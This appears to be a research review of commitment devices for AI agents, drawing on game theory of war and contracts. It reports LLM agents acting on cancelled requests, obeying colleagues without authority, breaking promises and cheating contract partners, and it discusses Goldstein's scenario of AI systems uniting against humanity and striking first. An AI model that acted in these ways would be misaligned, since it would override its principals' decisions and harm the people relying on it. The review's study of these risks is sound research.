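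The small model Qwen3.5-9B still acted on the promise in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few turns later. Larger models had the opposite problem of dropping the promise when a colleague with no authority over it told them to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%. Some models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, although one badly specified request caused some of these cases.

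A paragraph explaining who could cancel a request led both larger models to check with Alice instead. The smaller models still acted on cancelled promises, but keeping a written list of commitments stopped four of the five models tested from doing so. A platform could adopt the proposal to let the affected party cancel any commitment, but its agents would need to remember whom they owed and recognise who was entitled to release them.

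### Breaking promises for gain

Models often break promises in games where doing so benefits them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games, telling each model what it had publicly announced and then letting it choose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. For most models, the written reasoning usually showed little sign that the model had noticed it was breaking its word.

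The average needs careful interpretation because the experimenters wrote the announcements and the prompts told the models to maximise their payout. GPT-5 broke its announcement half the time in a game where diners split a bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. It did so 83% of the time in a game where players can put up to five tokens into a shared pool but each does best by contributing nothing. A model that ignored the announcements and always made the most profitable choice would be expected to break them at the same rates, since that choice contradicts one of two possible announcements in the first game and five of six in the second. The results therefore show that an announcement written by someone else has little effect on a model told to maximise its payoff, much as game theory predicts for non-binding announcements.

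A companion study removed one of these limits. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents write their own announcements over ten rounds, after first writing a private plan. The prompts still told them to maximise their outcome. When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
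|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in the model's private plan. But a plan that a model writes on request may not reflect how it reaches its decision.

The restaurant game shows why a count of broken promises can mislead. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8, because the others pay most of the extra cost. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements and still earned 2.99 each, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. When Shi and colleagues mixed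 Claude and GPT agents, the agents began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. Within four rounds they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their trust in one another rose, but they still didn't cooperate, and each earned only 2.

A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the others averaged 2.62. It seemed to treat the others' announcements as promises, and ordered cheaply when they said they would do the same. So an agent that keeps its side of a bargain can do badly if it believes partners that don't treat their own announcements as binding.

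### Contracts that nobody enforces

Written agreements do not solve the problem on their own. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several simulated weeks. Each agent was free to breach, unlike in experiments where a program enforces the terms. In 16% to 90% of episodes, agents cheated partners that were keeping to the contract, and they did not become more reliable when the contract was easier to fulfil.

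Telling the agents not to cheat, or describing institutions that gave them a reason not to, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, at a considerable cost in profit. This is good news for a principal that wants an honest agent, but less reassuring for the other party, because the principal writes the instructions and can probably reverse them as easily. Trusted hardware might help by proving which instructions the agent had received.

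The agents also had trouble deciding what to agree to. In one setting with very unpredictable supplies, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. Unless prompted, the agents didn't add clauses for what should happen if something went wrong. Enforcing those contracts would have held some of the agents to bad deals.

### Agents as commitment devices

If an agent is itself to serve as the commitment device, an idea from Hammond and colleagues, it would have to do what its principal authorised and nothing more, which current models do not always do. In the simulated team chat, Wei and colleagues also tested what happened when Alice cancelled her request and a colleague with no authority over it then said to go ahead. Without the paragraph explaining who could cancel a request, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in at least 67%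 of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

A commitment device has to keep its promises to outsiders and also stay within what its principal has authorised. An agent that exceeds its authority might promise a buyer something its principal never approved. The principal would then have to honour a bad deal or disown it, and disowning it would give later buyers a reason to doubt the agent. The danger is greater with threats, because the agent might punish someone who had complied, and a target who expects that has less reason to comply. Until developers can show that capable agents stay within their instructions, a principal may do better to let the agent negotiate and leave the penalty to a simpler program that both sides can check.

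## Commitment problems as a cause of war

Unlike firms, states have no court above them that can enforce their agreements. Political scientists have long blamed this for war, often without explaining why it would lead two sensible governments to fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) worked out when the inability to make binding promises is enough to cause a war, and so which wars a better commitment device might prevent.

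### Why a better deal than war should exist

War destroys value, whoever wins. Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 1, and A would win a war for it with probability p. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by a and B's by b, so A can expect p − a from war and B can expect 1 − p − b. A prefers a peaceful split to war if A's share is above p − a, and B does if A's share is below p + b. Both states therefore prefer any split between those limits to war. These splits form the bargaining range, which is a + b wide and so exists whenever war destroys value.

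Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Each could instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31.

The argument assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that the states don't enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thought these assumptions fairly undemanding, and they rule out some familiar explanations of war. For example, a war can't be explained just by a leader's reasonable expectation that its gains would exceed its costs, because both sides would have gained even more from some deal. An explanation has to show why they failed to reach one.

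### Bluffing and indivisible stakes

Fearon offered three explanations: private information combined with reasons to bluff, the inability to commit, and stakes that the parties cannot divide.

Private information can lead to war. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and A has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A 0.1 and would cost B either 0.1 or 0.4. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands 0.6, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if war would cost it 0.4. A then gets 0.9 half the time and an expected 0.4 from war the other half, for an average of 0.65. This is more than the 0.6 A could get without risking war, so A demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of war.

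B could tell A how much a war would cost B. But B would claim the lower cost whether or not it was true, because A would demand less if it believed the claim. Fearon showed that in this kind of game, announcements alone generally change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. A state can prove its resolve only by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and this may itself make war more likely.

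Fearon used the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once, partly because it had much better intelligence about Russian forces. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but it could not easily correct the Russians' overconfidence. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

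Fearon took indivisible stakes less seriously as a cause of war. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, but states can usually settle such disputes by paying each other, bringing other issues into the deal, taking turns or drawing lots. He noted that Mafia families had apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation for war. A war over something indivisible already works like a lottery that A wins with probability p, except that the fighting harms both sides. Both would do better to hold the same lottery without fighting, but the loser might then refuse to hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. He was left with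 two explanations for war, information and commitment.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose A and B will divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The winner of a war takes every remaining prize, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 tomorrow.

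If A fights today, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, a war tomorrow would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so B can offer just 0.2 then and A will accept. Even if B gives up all of today's prize, A gets only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from peace.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Peace without a binding promise | 1.2 at most | 0.8 at least | 2.0 |
| Peace, with B bound to leave A 0.6 tomorrow | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

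A therefore attacks, although B would willingly have made concessions to avoid war. If B could bind itself to leave A a share of 0.6 tomorrow, both would do better than in a war. Any promised share between 0.5 and 0.7 would work, provided B also gives A all of today's prize.

Neither state in this example is greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon stressed that the declining state may fight even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. He suggested that something like this happened in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy.

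A might try to solve the problem by binding itself to fight tomorrow unless B offers better terms. Fearon saw this threat as the counterpart of the rising state's promise. It would not be enough here, because B can get 0.6 from a war tomorrow and so would concede at most 0.4 to avoid one. That would raise A's total to at most 1.4, less than the 1.5 it gets by attacking today, so only a promise by B prevents the war in this case.

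Under Powell's general condition, such wars can occur when the shift in power is larger than the losses that peace avoids. B can secure 0.3 by fighting today or 0.6 by waiting and fighting tomorrow, a shift of 0.3. The two sides would together lose only 0.2 by fighting. Because the shift is larger than this loss, no promise that B would have reason to keep can satisfy A.

A slower shift might leave room for peace. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.65, B would have to leave it at least 0.55 tomorrow, and A could get 1.55 in total without a war. B might therefore limit its own growth, since it would then get 0.45, compared with 0.3 if A attacked today. Fearon interpreted the old European custom of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

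### First strikes and strategic ground

An advantage to striking first can create the same difficulty. Suppose two evenly matched states are dividing a prize worth 1. Each wins a war with probability 0.65 if it attacks first, and war reduces each state's payoff by 0.1. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 to either state, and no division of the prize gives both that much. Both would prefer an equal split to a war in which either might strike first, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. Repeated dealings don't help if the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate.

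Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every stable settlement. European leaders in 1914 believed the advantages were great, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thought such advantages were more likely to narrow the bargaining range, so that a misjudged bluff more easily ends in war.

The thing in dispute can also be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use any concession to press for more, and the Winter War followed. But Powell, drawing on a later model of Fearon's, showed that if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the parties can keep adjusting the terms without fighting. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, shifts the balance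 suddenly and by a large amount.

Powell also described a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival but find that doing so indefinitely costs more than fighting once. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

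### How much commitment problems explain

These models show how commitment problems could cause a war. It is harder to show that they caused a particular war. Fearon thought that even in 1914, German leaders seemed to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Their fear of Russia's future strength made them more willing to risk war, but it probably did not cause the war by itself.

Powell argued that private information poorly explains long wars, because each side learns how strong the other is by fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. By then both sides usually know each other's abilities well, so something else must be keeping them from a deal. He made a similar point about Britain in 1939. The British government became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, whereas in the usual information models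 greater certainty should have led to a settlement.

The best-known evidence comes from how civil wars end. Walter's 1997 paper *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* reported that negotiation ended 55% of the wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Both sides normally keep their armies after a war between states, but a civil war settlement usually requires at least one side to disarm, which leaves it unable to enforce the rest of the agreement. This resembles the shifting-power example, except that the settlement causes the shift.

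Walter found that negotiations to end civil wars always succeeded if an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the combatants' aims, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed otherwise. In a later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter studied every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992 and again found that they rarely end in a settlement without active outside help.

The pattern is what one would expect if commitment were the main obstacle, but it does not prove that the guarantees caused it, because outside powers might prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to last. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* also questions whether a guarantee has to involve force at all. *Mediated War and Civil War*, a review of this research, describes Hartzell and Hoddie's finding that peace may last longer when the parties share political,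 territorial, military and economic power and put those arrangements into practice. Like slower growth in the example, sharing power could help by preventing either side from becoming so weak that it has to rely on the other's goodwill.

*War Is in the Error Term* makes the broader criticism that Fearon's conditions, though necessary for war between rational states, are not sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had partly anticipated this. He conceded that the lack of a world government cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not, because neither dispute takes place under one. Disputes differ in how far power is shifting and how much a war would cost.

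### What AI commitment devices could repair

In the shifting-power example, B has to bind the government it will have tomorrow. That government could break B's promise by keeping 0.8 instead of 0.4, which would leave A only 0.2. It could also go to war, which would be worth 0.6 to B. A penalty larger than 0.4 would deter both. But B must set up the penalty today in a way that it cannot undo tomorrow, when it is stronger.

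An AI agent jointly controlled by the two states might help by holding B's deposit, checking whether the agreed payments have arrived, and giving the deposit to A if they have not. Compliance would then depend less on who governs B when the payments fall due. Similar agents could monitor limits on weapons, so neither side would have to bear the cost of permanent deterrence that troubled Eisenhower.

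Such an agent can bind its principal only in matters it controls. It could hold money, and perhaps keep a weapons system switched off. It is harder to see how it could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans, which would have depended on many decisions by diplomats and generals. If B can reprogram the agent or seize the machine it runs on, A still has to trust B.

First-strike advantages are difficult to remove for a related reason. A binding pledge not to attack would solve the problem in principle, but a successful attack might destroy whatever was supposed to enforce the pledge. For example, if the attacker had put down a deposit that it would forfeit by attacking, the other state might not survive to collect it. An agent's promise not to attack also does not restrain the weapons that its principal controls by other means.

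Private information can cause war even when every agreement is perfectly binding. In the example where A demands 0.9, both sides trust each other to honour a settlement, but A risks war because it doesn't know how much war would cost B. The Effective Altruism Foundation discusses a result by Fey and Ramsay that shows how hard this kind of problem can be to solve. If two sides are unsure of each other's strength and free to reject any settlement, a settlement that always keeps the peace has to give each side at least what it would expect from war if it were as strong as possible. Suppose each side, at its strongest, would expect to win with probability 0.7, and war costs each of them 0.1. The settlement then has to give each side 0.6, which is impossible with a prize worth 1. For such a settlement to exist, the two sides' costs of war would have to total at least 0.4.

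An AI agent could reduce this difficulty if it ran in sealed hardware and could credibly promise to forget what it had seen. It could inspect both sides' military secrets and publish only an estimate of who would win. With such an agent, Japan might have shown its strength in 1904 without giving away its plans. Both sides would still have to believe that the secrets were genuine, and a state with a reason to bluff would have a reason to falsify them.

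### Goldstein on war between humans and AI systems

AI systems could also be parties to a conflict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with humans' goals, and have power roughly comparable to humanity's.

Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are both especially likely between these extremes.

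The first commitment problem is a shift in power. AI performance tends to improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to build better ones. Humanity would then be in A's position, strong now but expecting to become weaker. Humanity might attack while it still could, or the AI systems might expect this and attack first.

The obvious compromises would themselves change the balance of power, as the Finnish islands might have. Letting AI systems improve themselves would make them stronger, and an off switch would make them weaker. Goldstein sees no easy middle ground, though Powell's result about gradual concessions suggests that one could exist if each step were small and both sides could check it. Sudden jumps in ability would rule it out. Goldstein's main remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit the use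 of AI to improve AI. This resembles B's decision to limit its own growth, which left B better off than a war would have.

Goldstein's second commitment problem is how to keep a war limited once it has started. Human enemies often observe obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return. He suggests creating parallels deliberately, for example by giving AI systems their own territory or publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers.

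In his model of this problem, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore wants to hold back if it expects the other to, so a credible commitment by either one would be enough for both to hold back. Fearon thought two states should be able to solve this kind of game simply by talking. The harder task may be agreeing on what counts as holding back, which a commitment device cannot settle.

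Goldstein's case rests on analogy, since no such war has happened. It also depends on AI systems acting together against humans, which he thinks they could do even without a government of their own. His argument about shifting power would be weaker if AI systems could bind their future selves in a way that humans could verify, because they could then make the promise that B needed to make. Humans would have to be credible too, since an AI system offered legal rights in return for restraint might have reason to doubt that the next government would respect those rights.

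### Two pledges from 2026

AI developers already make promises about what they will do as their systems grow more powerful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

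The company made the original pledge unilaterally and could rewrite it. As rivals caught up, the company would have had more to lose by keeping it, since a pause would have let them move ahead. The company promises less under the new policy, but the promise may be more credible, because a company with a large lead gives up less by pausing.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

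The auditor could help with the information problem by letting the other signatories learn whether a company had kept its word. But the accord sets no legal penalty for failing an audit. The outside powers in the civil wars Walter studied had agreed to enforce the terms, whereas a company that breaks the accord mainly risks its reputation and perhaps its standing with the government. Those risks may not deter a company that expects to gain a decisive lead by breaking its word.

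## Contracts that need every party's consent

Dafoe and colleagues suggested that commitment devices requiring several parties' agreement, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion. A buyer and a seller might both agree to a fine for failing to deliver, but the target of a threat would not agree to be punished for refusing a demand. Nobody has a reason to sign a contract that leaves them worse off than having no contract, so if agents could bind themselves only by joint contracts, each commitment should benefit everyone who signs it.

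How much this protects someone depends on what will happen to them if they don't sign.

### Signing up to pay protection money

In the threat game, the target loses 4 points if it gives in and 6 if the threatener punishes it. If the threatener loses 1 point by punishing and only jointly signed commitments are binding, it faces no fine for dropping its threat and would back down. The target therefore expects to lose nothing without a contract and will not sign one that makes it lose 4.

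Now suppose the threatener would gain 1 point by punishing, perhaps because it has stolen data from the target that it can sell. Its threat is then credible without a commitment device. Like any blackmailer, it only needs to assure the target that paying will end the matter, and it can do this with a contract under which the target pays 4 points and the threatener erases the data.

| | Target | Threatener | Total |
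|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, threatener sells the data | −6 | 1 | −5 |
| Both sign, target pays 4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

Any payment between 1 and 6 points would leave both parties better off than no contract, so the target signs and pays what amounts to protection money. The contract helps the target only because the threatener had already made refusing so harmful to it.

A threatener therefore has a reason to make refusal worse for the target before it offers a contract. If it would lose 1 point by punishing, it might spend 2 points finding a buyer for the data, so that punishing would earn it 1 point. It could then collect 4 points from the target and end up 2 points ahead. Requiring consent protects the target only if the threatener cannot change the no-contract outcome this way.

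The threatener might also use a contract with a third party. Schelling's house buyer did this with his bet, which the seller never agreed to. An extortionist could agree to pay an accomplice 2 points if it backs down. Everyone who signs this contract consents to it, and it makes the threat credible just as the fine did.

A platform could block such contracts by requiring a signature from anyone they might hurt. But then a shop could veto a rival's contract with a cheaper supplier. A narrower rule might require the target's signature only for commitments to harm someone, but the platform would still have to distinguish harm from ordinary competition.

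### When each side makes its own offers

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) studied players who can bind themselves without anyone else's consent. Before playing a game, the players simultaneously make binding offers to pay one another, with the payments depending on what everyone does. The offers cost nothing to make, and everyone knows all the payoffs. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people who can bargain without cost should reach an efficient outcome, meaning one with no joint gains left unclaimed. Jackson and Wilkie found that binding offers do not always achieve this.

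In one example, two players decide whether to contribute to a shared project. A player who contributes loses 5 points. The first contribution gives each player 4 points, and the second gives each player another 3.

| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a pair of promises seems to solve it. If each player promises to give the other 2 points for contributing, neither can gain by not contributing, and both can contribute and end up with 2 points each.

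But if Column makes this promise, Row can do better by promising Column 1.1 points for every contribution either of them makes. Together, the two promises change the payoffs as follows.

| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row now does better by not contributing, whatever Column does, and Column's best reply is to contribute. Row gets 2.9 points instead of 2, but the combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. Column could do the same to Row, so the two promises that would produce the best outcome are not stable.

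For two-player games, Jackson and Wilkie derived a test based on what each player could secure if only that player could make offers. An outcome can be stable only if it gives each player at least that much. In the contribution game, either player could secure almost 3 points this way, but the two can get at most 4 between them, so no outcome passes. No outcome passes in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, when mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 5. Either player could defect and pay the other slightly more than 1 point to cooperate, keeping almost 4, but the two can get at most 6 between them.

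Binding offers can support mutual cooperation in some dilemmas. For example, if a lone defector gets only 4 points and the other payoffs stay the same, either player could secure only about 3 alone, which mutual cooperation already gives them. But Jackson and Wilkie also found games with a good equilibrium that stops being stable once players can make binding offers, because each player tries to pay the other to move to an outcome it prefers.

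Unilateral offers can fail to produce cooperation even when players only promise each other money. This problem is separate from coercion, since nobody in the contribution game threatens anyone, and it is another reason to prefer joint contracts. Jackson and Wilkie concluded that players would need more complicated joint contracts, with some commitment not to add unilateral offers later. A follow-up, *Alternate contracts for side payments*, found that efficient equilibria of a certain type are more likely to survive if the two players take turns making offers.

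### What a third party changes

Adding a third player makes good outcomes much easier to support. With three or more players, binding offers can support any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as some equilibrium of the original game. The third player needs no stake in the game and can simply hold deposits for the others.

With only two players, each can cancel the other's pledges. If Row pledges to pay Column 10 points for taking some action, Column can pledge to give the 10 points back. If Row instead pledges 10 points each to Column and to a third player, Column would have to pay Row 20 points to cancel the pledge but would receive only 10. So Row can bind itself more firmly when there is a third player.

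A third party would help a threatener in the same way. The threatener in the threat game could pledge to pay the target 2 points if the threatener backed down. But the target could pledge to return them, and the threatener would again lose nothing by backing down. If the threatener instead pledged the 10 points to an outsider, the target would have to offer the threatener more than 9 points to make backing down better than punishing and losing 1 point. The target would lose only 4 points by giving in, so it would give in. An escrow service that helped two traders cooperate could therefore also support this threat, unless it refused pledges that the target had not signed.

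### Contracts at someone else's expense

A contract that benefits everyone who signs it may still harm other people. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge the price a monopolist would choose, each earns 5 points. Either could lower its price slightly, take all the customers and earn almost 10, so competition would normally drive their profits to zero.

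Jackson and Wilkie showed how binding payments can keep two firms from undercutting each other. Each firm promises to pay the other 5 points if it undercuts the monopoly price while the other keeps to it. Neither firm then gains by undercutting, so the price stays high. Both firms would sign this as a joint contract, and their customers would pay the higher price.

Jackson and Wilkie also studied firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Binding offers can sustain the monopoly outcome among three or more identical firms but not between two, and they noted that the failure with two firms is good for society. An outcome that is efficient for the players in a game may therefore be bad overall.

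### Agents that learn to pay one another

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested joint contracts on artificial agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. One agent proposed a contract, and any other agent could veto it. If everyone accepted, the contract transferred rewards between the agents based on their actions. The agents could still choose any action, but they could not avoid the transfers.

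Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5 points. If only one defects, both now end up with −1.5, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Both accept the contract because they would otherwise defect and each get −2.

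Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If agents can observe the whole game, one fixed agent makes the proposals, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible combined payoff. However, the proposer keeps the entire gain, because it can charge the others so much for signing that they are no better off than without a contract.

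This makes the no-contract outcome very important. If the threatener who can sell stolen data proposes the contract, the theorem predicts that it will charge the target 6 points rather than 4, since the target loses 6 by refusing. The result is efficient in that nobody sells the data, but the target gains nothing from its right to refuse.

The theorem also fails if more than one agent can propose contracts. An agent may then use one contract to steer the game to a position where it would do well without a second, so that the other agent has to offer it more in the second. Christoffersen and colleagues described an example in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a contract under which one agent cooperates and the other defects. Their combined payoff is −3, although mutual cooperation would give them −2. So agents may manipulate the no-contract outcome without making threats.

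In the experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents played five kinds of game, with five training runs for each setting. One game, Cleanup, rewards agents for eating apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning itself earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to others. Under the contract, an agent received some of the other agents' reward for each piece of waste it removed.

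In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint outcome at all three group sizes, while agents that learned separately or could only give one another gifts did not. Contracts at first worked less well in large Cleanup groups, probably because the proposer settled on poor terms before the others had learned how to respond to good ones. Christoffersen and colleagues then had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning what to propose. In the three more complex games, these agents almost always did at least as well as a single program trained to control the whole group. The exception was a two-agent game with enough apples for both, where there was little conflict to resolve.

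The comparison with a single controller makes the contracts look somewhat better than they are, because a controller becomes harder to train as the group grows. The researchers also designed the contracts themselves and left the agents to choose one number, such as the payment for removing waste. The experiments therefore show that learning agents can choose that number well, which is easier than working out what a contract should cover.

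### Plans that bind only if everyone commits

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) removes the payments. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. The plan binds the agents only if all of them commit. Otherwise each agent chooses its own action freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without joint commitment, they almost always defected. Zhu and colleagues also tried the method of Christoffersen and colleagues, which ended in mutual defection. They attributed this to the lack of contract terms designed for the game, which suggests that the method's earlier success depended a good deal on the researchers' choice of contracts.

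Committing to several steps at once made other deals possible. In one game, an agent can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2, but neither has a reason to do this in a single round. Agents that could commit to a sequence of moves learned to take turns, gaining an average of half a point each per round. In another game, groups of up to ten agents decided whether to contribute to a shared pool, and they accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time. In that game, training penalised agents for proposing plans that would leave anyone worse off than if they had all acted independently. The penalty helps agents find good deals, but it also trains them not to make the kind of proposal an extortionist would make.

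### Language models that write their own contracts

Language models can negotiate terms that no researcher has written for them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model play a board game. Each player has to cross a grid of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing.

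The study used six models and 80 boards. On 20 boards, both players could finish alone, and on another 20 neither could. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed Red's help. Without a contract, the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they broke these promises 32% of the time on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a binding contract before the game started. In the formal version, another model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payments, both players approved it, and a program carried it out. In the natural-language version, the other model treated the conversation as the contract and decided whether it covered each move.

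Formal contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The difference between formal and natural-language contracts was clearest on the boards where neither player could finish alone. There, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a formal one, but only 46% with a natural-language one.

The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the formal ones. Neither kind usually covered enough, so the models still had to make further deals during the game. They proposed fewer than half as many of these deals under natural-language contracts as under formal ones. When a model turned down a deal, it gave the existing contract as its reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% of the time under formal ones. The models seem to have relied too heavily on natural-language contracts that did not fully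 meet their needs.

Across all types of contract, the models reached agreement 86% of the time. But players who had both agreed to a natural-language contract reached the goal together less often than players without any contract. This counts against the argument that nobody signs a contract that leaves them worse off. Consent protects an agent only if it can work out what it is agreeing to and what will happen if it refuses.

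Red, the stronger player, was not especially good at using its position either. On the boards where only Blue needed help, formal contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. Red did better in another version, where players bargained over how many points to transfer when someone reached the goal. When Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers, the resulting contracts entitled it to an average of 7.4 points more than it had to give. More capable models might exploit such advantages more. Wyse and colleagues mostly ran each board once per model, and they never paired different models.

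### Why these experiments say little about threats

None of the three experiments let an agent use the commitment device to threaten another, because no agent could bind itself alone to punish a refusal. The contracts could transfer rewards, bind agents to actions that everyone had agreed to, or pay for moves on a board.

In most of the games, agents also had little to threaten each other with. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma hurts its partner by defecting, but it would defect anyway if they had no agreement. Some versions of Harvest, another apple-gathering game, give agents a beam for punishing one another, but Christoffersen and colleagues left it out. In their traffic game, each car loses 1 point for every moment of delay and an ambulance loses 100. A car could presumably have blocked the ambulance while losing few points itself and demanded payment to move, but only the ambulance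 could propose a contract.

Zhu and colleagues did consider a hostile partner that always proposes defection. Their agents had learned to reject a plan in which they cooperated and the partner defected, and to defect in response. They had also learned to accept the reverse, so only the right to refuse protected the partner from a one-sided deal. But a partner that always defects makes no threat, because it offers nothing in return for compliance. In the board game, Red could pressure Blue by refusing to help, but it could not make Blue worse off than if Red had ignored it.

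The experiments are good evidence that enforceable joint contracts can help AI agents cooperate when nobody can make it worse for a party to refuse. They do not show how often agents would use a commitment device for extortion, or whether requiring every party's consent would reduce it. So they cannot settle whether the ability to commit does more good than harm.

A better test would let agents punish one another and compare commitment devices that one agent can use alone with devices that need the target's signature. Researchers could vary whether the threatener loses or gains a point by punishing, and whether it can give up points beforehand to change this. If the reasoning about protection money is right, requiring the target's signature should stop extortion when the threatener would lose a point by punishing and cannot change that, but not when it would gain one.

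## Commitments that depend on what the other side does

Regulators could also look at the content of a commitment, whoever signed it. In Chicken, the driver who throws out the steering wheel makes an unconditional commitment and gains at the other driver's expense. A conditional commitment solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one player committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. Agents limited to conditional commitments might therefore cooperate more and coerce less.

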